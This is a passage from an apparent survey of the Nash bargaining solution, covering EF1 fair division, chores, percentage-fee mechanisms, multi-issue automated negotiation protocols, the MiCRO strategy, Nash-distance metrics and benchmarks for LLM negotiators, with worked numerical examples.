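EF1 also singles out the product among many other rules. Maximising the sum of utilities fails EF1, because if Ben values every good slightly more than Ann does, he gets everything. Suksompong (2022) showed in *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* that, among rules that apply the same function to everyone's utility and maximise the total, only the one using the logarithm always gives an EF1 allocation, and this rule is the same as maximising the Nash product. *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) reports that Yuen and Suksompong extended this result to rules that maximise any function of the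 utilities. *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare* (2026) shows that the product is still the only such rule if envy has to disappear only after the removal of k goods, for any fixed k. Someone who doubts scale invariance can therefore use EF1 to justify the product, but must still accept that a fixed ranking of utilities should determine the allocation, which already implies IIA.

### Where the guarantee stops

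The exchange argument requires every allocation of the goods to be available, because it involves moving one good and leaving the rest where they are. The Nice-or-Die domain has only three fixed offers, so the argument does not apply there.

The EF1 guarantee also depends on additive values. Caragiannis and colleagues gave examples with subadditive values, and others with complementary goods, in which no allocation is both EF1 and Pareto optimal. With submodular values, the largest product guarantees only a weaker condition. After some good is removed from Ben's bundle, adding the rest to Ann's bundle would at most double its value to her.

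The proof also assumes that everyone gets nothing if they fail to agree. Suppose instead that Ben already owns the painting and the clock, and Ann owns the vase. Ben values his two goods at 13 and could do better only by getting the vase as well. No trade benefits both, so they keep what they have, and Ann would still envy Ben if any one of his goods were removed. EF1 fails here because it compares whole bundles, whereas Nash's rule compares gains over the disagreement outcome.

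When the items are burdens, both maximizing and minimizing the product of costs can give a bad division. Suppose washing up costs Ann 1 and Ben 9, while ironing costs Ann 9 and Ben 1. The product is largest, at 81, when each does the chore they hate more, and smallest, at zero, when one person does everything. For chores that people can share, *Competitive division of a mixed manna* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2017) instead considers Pareto optimal divisions where the product of costs has a critical point, such as a local maximum or minimum. These divisions are free of envy, but there can be many of them. One example with two people and three chores has four, with costs of (1, 2), (1.5, 1.5), (2, 1) and (2.5, 0.83). Any rule that always picks one such division must sometimes change its choice abruptly when preferences change slightly.

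All these calculations assume that the reported values are true. *Fairness and Incentive Compatibility via Percentage Fees* (Dobzinski, Oren and Vondrák, 2024) shows that no mechanism with ordinary payments can make honesty everyone's best strategy and still guarantee even an approximation to the largest product. If honesty is Ben's best strategy, the mechanism in effect offers him prices that do not depend on his own report. Suppose Ann values a lamp at 1 and a rug at 10, and Ben values them at 10 and 1,000. The best allocation gives Ben the rug, and he will choose it only if its price exceeds the lamp's by at most 990. If Ben instead values the lamp at 10,000 and the rug at 11,000, the best allocation gives him the lamp, for a product of 100,000 instead of 11,000. But he still takes the rug, because it is worth 1,000 more to him and costs at most 990 more. With larger values, the loss can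 be arbitrarily large.

Their remedy is to charge each person a percentage of the value they receive. Ben keeps a fraction equal to the product of the others' values under the chosen allocation, divided by the largest product they could reach without him. The value he keeps is therefore the full Nash product divided by a number he cannot influence, so he wants the product to be as large as possible and has no reason to lie. This works only if someone can check afterwards what the goods were worth to him. A tax return might show that for a business licence, but not for a family painting.

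## Software agents that negotiate over discrete and interdependent issues

A program needs both sides' utilities to find the deal with the largest Nash product. Agents that negotiate for different owners usually keep their utilities secret, because an opponent that knew them could demand more. Researchers in automated negotiation therefore study how close such agents can get to the Nash solution, or to another good deal, by exchanging offers.

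### The standard setting

*Tackling the Protocol Problem in Automated Negotiation* (Mohammad, 2025) gives the example of a procurement manager who negotiates with a supplier over quantity, price and delivery date. Each is an *issue* with a short list of possible values, and a contract consists of one value for each issue. Five quantities, ten prices and four dates allow 200 possible contracts.

In the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, two agents usually take turns. Each can accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or leave, and if they have not agreed by the deadline, both get their disagreement utilities. Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa (2025), in *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations*, describe the usual utility function as a weighted sum over the m issues:

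u(contract) = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ,

where eⱼ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent likes the value chosen for issue j, and the weights wⱼ add up to 1. Such utilities are *additive*, or linear.

The number of contracts is finite, so the feasible set is never convex if it has more than one point. But with additive utilities and many small issues, the gaps along its Pareto frontier are small. An arbitrator who wants to maximise a weighted sum of the two parties' utilities can choose the best value for each issue separately. As she shifts weight from one party to the other, her choices switch one issue at a time, and the resulting contracts are the corners of the convex hull's Pareto frontier. If no issue has a weight above 0.1 in either party's utility function, moving from one of these contracts to the next changes neither party's utility by more than 0.1. This makes it hard for two very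 different contracts to tie for the largest Nash product.

### When the value of one issue depends on another

Additive utilities are often unrealistic. Ito, Hattori and Klein (2007), in *Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents*, point out that engineers designing a car cannot add the values of a carburettor and an engine, because each is only useful if it suits the other. Mohammad's supplier likewise prefers a large order if delivery is late but a small one if it is early.

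Suppose a shop and a supplier negotiate only the size of an order and its delivery week, and both get zero if they fail to agree. The shop needs either a small order immediately, to fill its shelves, or a large one in week 3, when its warehouse will be empty. Each cell gives the shop's gain first, then the supplier's.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small order** | 10, 4 | 6, 3 | 2, 3 |
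| **Medium order** | 6, 3 | 5, 5 | 3, 6 |
| **Large order** | 2, 1 | 3, 4 | 4, 10 |

Switching from a small order to a large one lowers the supplier's utility by 3 in week 1 but raises it by 7 in week 3, so the supplier's utility is not a sum of separate values for order size and date. Both parties' utilities have two peaks, one at a small order in week 1 and one at a large order in week 3, with lower values between them.

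Only three contracts are Pareto optimal, with gains of (10, 4), (5, 5) and (4, 10). The midpoint between the two outer contracts is (7, 7), so the compromise at (5, 5) falls well below the line joining them. The outer contracts tie for the largest Nash product at 40, while the compromise has a product of 25.

Additive utilities would rule out this pattern. For each party, the total utility of "small, week 1" and "large, week 3" would equal that of "small, week 3" and "large, week 1", because both pairs contain the same four options. The second pair would therefore also average (7, 7), but in the table it averages (2, 2).

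The hills also make negotiation harder. Even an agent that knew both parties' utilities would get stuck at the medium order in week 2 if it changed one issue by one step at a time, because every such change lowers the product. Agents that don't know their opponent's utilities often assume that it will like offers similar to its own. Lopez-Carmona, Marsa-Maestre and colleagues (2011), in *A Region-Based Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol for Non-Monotonic Utility Spaces*, expected this assumption to work poorly when utilities have several peaks. In our example, it works poorly if the supplier has asked for a large order in week 3 and the shop has offered a small one in week 1. Changing the shop's offer to a medium order makes it more similar to the supplier's but cuts the supplier's gain from 4 to 3.

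Dents can also occur when an issue varies continuously, as with the volume of the nightclub's music. Lopez-Carmona and colleagues describe a robot that collects data from sensors for several service providers, each of whom wants it near their own sensors. They model the value of a location as a bell-shaped hill with height h and radius r. At distance D from the centre, the value is

h − 2hD²/r² if D is less than r/2, and 2h(r − D)²/r² from there out to r.

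Suppose two providers each have one sensor, the sensors are 100 metres apart, and each provider's utility is a hill centred on its sensor, with a height of 100 and a radius of 80 metres. Each provider gets 100 if the robot is at its own sensor, but only about 28 if the robot is midway. A coin toss between the two sensors would be worth 50 to each, yet the midpoint is still the only location that maximises the product of their utilities.

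### Utilities built from constraints

Ito and colleagues studied negotiations with many interdependent issues and a mediator. Fujita (2011) sets out the model in *Automated Multi-Agent Negotiation Protocols for Highly Nonlinear Utility Space*. Each agent has a list of *constraints*, and each constraint has a value and covers a block of contracts. The agent's utility from a contract is the total value of the constraints that the contract satisfies.

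In one of Fujita's examples, a constraint is worth 55 if issue 1 has a value from 3 to 7 and issue 2 has a value from 4 to 6. Suppose the agent has another constraint, worth 30, for values from 6 to 9 on issue 1 and from 5 to 8 on issue 2. A contract with values of 7 and 5 satisfies both constraints and is worth 85. One with values of 4 and 4 satisfies only the first and is worth 55, and one with values of 1 and 1 is worth nothing. With dozens of overlapping constraints, the utility function has many peaks and valleys. The model can also represent additive utilities if each constraint concerns a single issue.

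Ten issues with ten values each give 10 billion possible contracts, too many for an agent to evaluate one by one. So each agent in Ito and colleagues' protocol samples contracts at random, then looks for better ones nearby by *simulated annealing*, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse contract to avoid getting stuck at one that is better only than its neighbors. The agent then bids on the blocks around the best contracts it has found. The mediator looks for combinations of bids, one from each agent, whose blocks overlap, and picks the combination with the largest total value.

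The protocol fails if no bids overlap. If the shop and the supplier bid only on contracts worth more than 5 to them, the shop bids on three contracts, the supplier on two, and they have none in common. Fujita's remedy is to lower each agent's threshold by

C × (total number of contracts revealed − own number revealed) / total number revealed,

where C is a constant that the designer chooses. An agent that has revealed less therefore has to lower its threshold more. With C = 5, the shop's threshold falls by 2 to 3 and the supplier's by 3 to 2. Their bids now overlap on five contracts, including all three that are Pareto optimal.

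The mediator would still have to break a tie, because the small order in week 1 and the large order in week 3 both have a total value of 14. Because the protocol maximises the sum of the bids instead of the product, an agent could also secure the contract it prefers by exaggerating its bid. The protocol discourages this by making each agent pay the mediator the value of its winning bid. But an honest agent would then pay as much as the contract is worth to it, so it has a reason to bid less.

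Lopez-Carmona and colleagues report that the bidding protocol's performance drops drastically when utilities are very uneven. In their own protocol, two agents negotiate without a mediator by exchanging offers about whole regions of contracts. Once they agree on a region, they bargain over smaller regions inside it, and they return to a larger region if they find nothing acceptable. In simulations, the protocol produced deals close to the Pareto frontier.

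### Several Nash points and a mediator who looks for fairness

In *A Secure and Fair Protocol*, Fujita, Ito and Klein (2010) argue that when issues are interdependent and utilities are nonlinear, there can be several Nash solutions, and all of them can be worse than other deals in both total utility and fairness.

They say that this sets nonlinear domains apart from linear ones, which is true if the issues can vary continuously, because additive utilities that are linear in each issue then give a convex feasible set. It is not true of issues with a few discrete values. For example, the Nice-or-Die domain has three offers, so it amounts to a single issue with three values. Utilities over a single issue are trivially additive, yet two of the offers tie.

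The complaint about total utility and fairness also needs care when there are only two parties. For gains of x and y,

xy = [(x + y)² − (x − y)²] / 4.

No deal can have both a larger total gain than the Nash solution and a smaller difference between the two gains, because it would then have a larger product, and the Nash solution already has the largest product available. A deal may still improve on the Nash solution in one of these respects.

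With three parties, a single deal can do so, at least if one measures inequality by the variance of the gains, as Fujita's thesis does when comparing protocols. Suppose three parties can choose between gains of (12, 4, 4) and (2, 9, 10).

| Gains | Total | Variance | Smallest gain | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 4, 4) | 20 | 14.2 | 4 | 192 |
| (2, 9, 10) | 21 | 12.7 | 2 | 180 |

The product rule picks the first deal, although the second has a larger total and a lower variance. The worst-off party gets twice as much in the first deal, so whether the choice is unfair depends on the measure of fairness.

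Fujita and colleagues propose the Secure and Fair Mediator Protocol as an alternative. It first searches for the Pareto optimal contracts by nonlinear optimisation, then picks the one that does best on a fair-division criterion they call *approximated fairness*.

The search uses secure multi-party computation, so the agents do not have to reveal their utilities. A sum is the simplest example. The shop could split its gain of 10 into 37 and −27, and the supplier could split its gain of 4 into −15 and 19. One mediator receives 37 and −15 and adds them to get 22, while another receives −27 and 19 and gets −8. They add these results to get the total gain of 14, but neither learns what the contract is worth to the shop or to the supplier unless they pool the numbers they received.

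Fujita and colleagues report that in their simulations the protocol found agreements that maximised fairness and total utility. It also gave better outcomes than earlier protocols for nonlinear negotiation and handled large problems better. In the thesis, Fujita also compares the protocol with a search for the largest Nash product.

The comparison cannot show which rule is better, because a protocol designed to pick fair contracts should do well on fairness. An arbitrator who accepts scale invariance would not use totals or variances of utility. The stronger objection to the Nash solution here is that several very different contracts may maximize the Nash product, leaving the mediator no reason to choose one over another.

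### How often the Nash solution ties

Exact ties seem to be rare in practice. In *A New Bargaining Solution for Finite Offer Spaces*, de Jonge compared the Nash solution with his own rule on the domains from the 2012 and 2013 competitions. He found a tied Nash solution only in the Nice-or-Die domain. In six other domains the Nash solution was unique, but his rule picked a different deal.

In those six domains, the choice between rules affects the deal more often than ties do. This is not evidence that the Nash solution fails, because the other rule relies on sums of utilities and can select a different deal from the Nash product even on a convex set.

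The single tie shouldn't be given too much weight, partly because near ties cause the same trouble as exact ones. A more useful count would include domains where two very different deals have products within, say, 1 per cent of each other.

Second, competition domains mostly use additive utilities, which tend to keep neighbouring deals close together. Contracts with strongly interdependent issues, like those Ito and colleagues had in mind, can leave much wider gaps. Random landscapes cannot show how often real contracts do so, because that depends on what people negotiate about. Fujita made a similar point about testing protocols only on randomly generated utilities, and built a tool that can also generate landscapes with one, two or several hills.

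### Conceding one offer at a time

Unlike many competition agents, De Jonge's MiCRO strategy (Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers), introduced in 2022, does not try to learn its opponent's preferences from the opponent's offers. A MiCRO agent lists all possible offers from best to worst for itself and proposes them in that order. It moves to the next offer on its list only if its opponent has made at least as many different offers as the agent has. Otherwise it repeats an old one. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the worst offer it is currently willing to make, and never goes below its disagreement utility.

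Suppose Bill and Jack each use MiCRO, and the only possible offers are the seven Pareto optimal deals in Nash's barter.

| Round | Bill offers | Jack's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (18, 0) | Offers (2, 8) |
| 2 | (16, 2) | Offers (6, 7) |
| 3 | (14, 4) | Offers (8, 6) |
| 4 | (12, 5) | Accepts |

They agree on Nash's deal, although neither knows anything about the other's utilities. The result is the same if Jack starts. MiCRO uses only an agent's own ranking of the offers, not its utilities.

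Two MiCRO agents concede in step, each working down its own list of offers from best to worst. They agree as soon as some offer is among the top k on both lists, so they pick an offer whose worse position on the two lists is as high as possible. Nash's deal is fourth on both lists, and every other deal is fifth or lower on at least one of them, so the agents would agree on Nash's deal. Their agreement is always Pareto optimal if neither agent is indifferent between any two offers, because an offer that was better for both would be higher on both lists.

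This explains why MiCRO agents often end at or near the Nash solution. If the two parties' utilities are spread similarly over the offers, equal positions on their lists mean roughly equal fractions of each party's best gain. On a fairly symmetric set, the deal with equal fractions is usually close to the one with the largest product of gains. Mohammad describes MiCRO as achieving "a sense of fairness" in balanced scenarios, where the two sides need almost the same number of concessions to agree.

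In unbalanced scenarios, offers that the other side would never accept can change the result. Suppose Bill can also ask for all of Jack's goods in return for the book or for nothing. These deals are worth (20, −2) and (22, −6), so Jack would never accept them. But they go to the top of Bill's list, which lets him make two offers before he has to propose (18, 0). The agents then agree on (14, 4), which gives Bill 2 more and Jack 1 less than before and lowers the product from 60 to 56.

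The Nice-or-Die domain shows that MiCRO can also lead to a deal other than the Nash solution. The nice offer is second on both programs' lists, while each selfish offer is last on one, so the programs agree on the nice offer and gain 299 each. As in the concession game, no one has to break the tie between the selfish offers.

De Jonge (2022), in *MiCRO Agent 2022*, reports that MiCRO outperformed the top agents from the competitions of 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019. Opponents can hardly exploit MiCRO, but it cannot exploit weaker opponents either. This may help explain its mixed results in the competition, which rewards high average utility against all opponents. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues report that it came ninth out of 19 in 2022 and second out of 15 in 2023. In a later analysis of the 2022 agents, MiCRO formed the best equilibrium.

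De Jonge and his co-authors regard these results as a criticism of the competition. If an agent that learns nothing about its opponent can beat agents that do, the domains may be too simple to test learning. They present MiCRO as a benchmark for domains and strategies and do not recommend it for practical use. It would also be hard to use with 10 billion contracts, because an agent would first have to sort them all. Even at a million offers per second, working through the list would then take almost three hours.

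With three or more parties, MiCRO needs a different way to count concessions. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues compare each agent with its least generous opponent. They also considered letting an agent concede whenever its most generous opponent had made at least as many offers as it had, but two such agents would then keep conceding to each other while a third made no concessions and waited for a deal that suited it.

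This rule can lead to deadlock. An agent that is due to concede may accept another agent's offer instead of making a new one. If a third agent rejects that offer, nobody's count has gone up, so no agent concedes. Counting an acceptance as a concession solves the problem. The resulting strategy outperformed the winners of the three-agent competitions of 2015, 2017 and 2018.

Mohammad argues that researchers should put more effort into designing the rules of negotiation and less into designing strategies. Under alternating offers, agents have a reason to waste time, because an opponent short of time may concede more. In some evaluations, more than 75 per cent of offers were repeats. Under Mohammad's alternative, called TAU, an agent that starts repeating an offer must keep repeating it, and agents reach a deal only if they have all both proposed and accepted the same offer. For many discrete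 domains, Mohammad describes an equilibrium of TAU that leads to Pareto optimal deals. The equilibrium is fair in the same sense as the egalitarian rule, except that it uses a deal's position in each agent's ranking instead of its utility.

### The Nash point as a yardstick

Researchers who test agents know both sides' utilities, even if the agents don't, so they can calculate the Nash solution and measure how far from it the agents end up. This *Nash distance* is normally the straight-line distance between the two outcomes on the graph of utilities. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues list it among the competition's measures of fairness, along with the distance to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

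The measure becomes ambiguous when two deals tie. A researcher could use whichever Nash point the software finds first, the nearest one, or the average of the two. The table gives the distance from each possible result of the Nice-or-Die domain, whose scale runs from 0 to 1,000.

| Result | To B's favourite only | To the nearest Nash point | To the average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's favourite | 0 | 0 | 594 |
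| A's favourite | 1,188 | 0 | 594 |
| Nice offer | 715 | 715 | 397 |
| No deal | 1,013 | 1,013 | 820 |

A's favourite offer and B's favourite offer have the same Nash product. If the software stores only B's favourite as the Nash point and scores outcomes by their distance from it, A's favourite scores worse than no deal at all. If the software instead measures distance from the average of the two favourites, the compromise offer scores best, even though no offer gives the programs that average and the compromise has a lower Nash product than either favourite.

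The nearest Nash point is the most sensible of the three, but it does not help with near ties. If B's favourite were worth 1,001 to B, that deal would be the only Nash point, and the distance from A's favourite to the nearest Nash point would jump from 0 to about 1,189.

Mohammad proposes measuring an agreement's fairness by its distance to the nearest of several bargaining solutions, including the Nash, egalitarian, and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, to avoid relying on one disputed rule. In the Nice-or-Die domain, however, the Nash solution selects both selfish offers and the other two select the nice offer, so every possible agreement would get a perfect fairness score.

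The Nash product of the result, as a fraction of the largest possible product, is a better yardstick. Unlike the distance, this fraction does not depend on the units of utility. In the Nice-or-Die domain, both selfish offers score 100 per cent, the nice offer 56 per cent and no deal zero. If B's favourite were worth 1,001 to B, A's favourite would still score 99.9 per cent. Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues mention that the competitions from 2015 to 2018 used the Nash product to measure fairness.

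### Language models and recommended points

*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) compares deals between language-model agents with those recommended in bargaining theory, which it calls the "game-theoretic ground truth". It relies on Nash's conditions and on Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, which it treats as leading to essentially the same solution. For one group of tasks, it bases its measure of efficiency on Rubinstein's unique equilibrium.

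The Nash point is a more reasonable standard for agents haggling over a price that can take almost any value than for agents choosing from a short list of contracts. In the Nice-or-Die domain, alternating offers can lead to any of the three offers, so theory gives no single correct answer. Two language models that settled on the nice offer would be far from either Nash point, but not because of a mistake in reasoning. Rubinstein's model also assumes that each party knows the other's preferences. If the agents are instructed to keep their preferences private, a deal far from the Nash point may reflect what they did not know.

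Designers of such tests can avoid most of these problems by calculating the Nash product for every contract, which takes a computer almost no time for a few thousand contracts. They can then check whether very different contracts have almost the same product and, if so, accept any of them as a good result.

A designer could also train a generative model to recommend the Nash point directly. Such a model is easier to train if it outputs a pair of utilities instead of a contract, because utilities can change gradually during training, whereas a contract term such as order size can only jump from small to medium. Outputting utilities also avoids invalid combinations of issue values, but the model may output a pair that no contract gives.

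In the example of the shop and the supplier, a model that treats the gaps between contracts as if lotteries had filled them in will recommend gains of 7 each, with a product of 49. That is the right answer if the two parties are willing to toss a coin between a small order in week 1 and a large one in week 3. If they want a definite contract, someone has to convert the recommendation into one, and the contract nearest to (7, 7) is the medium order in week 2, which gives each party 5. Its product is 25, while the two contracts that the product rule would pick each have a product of 40.
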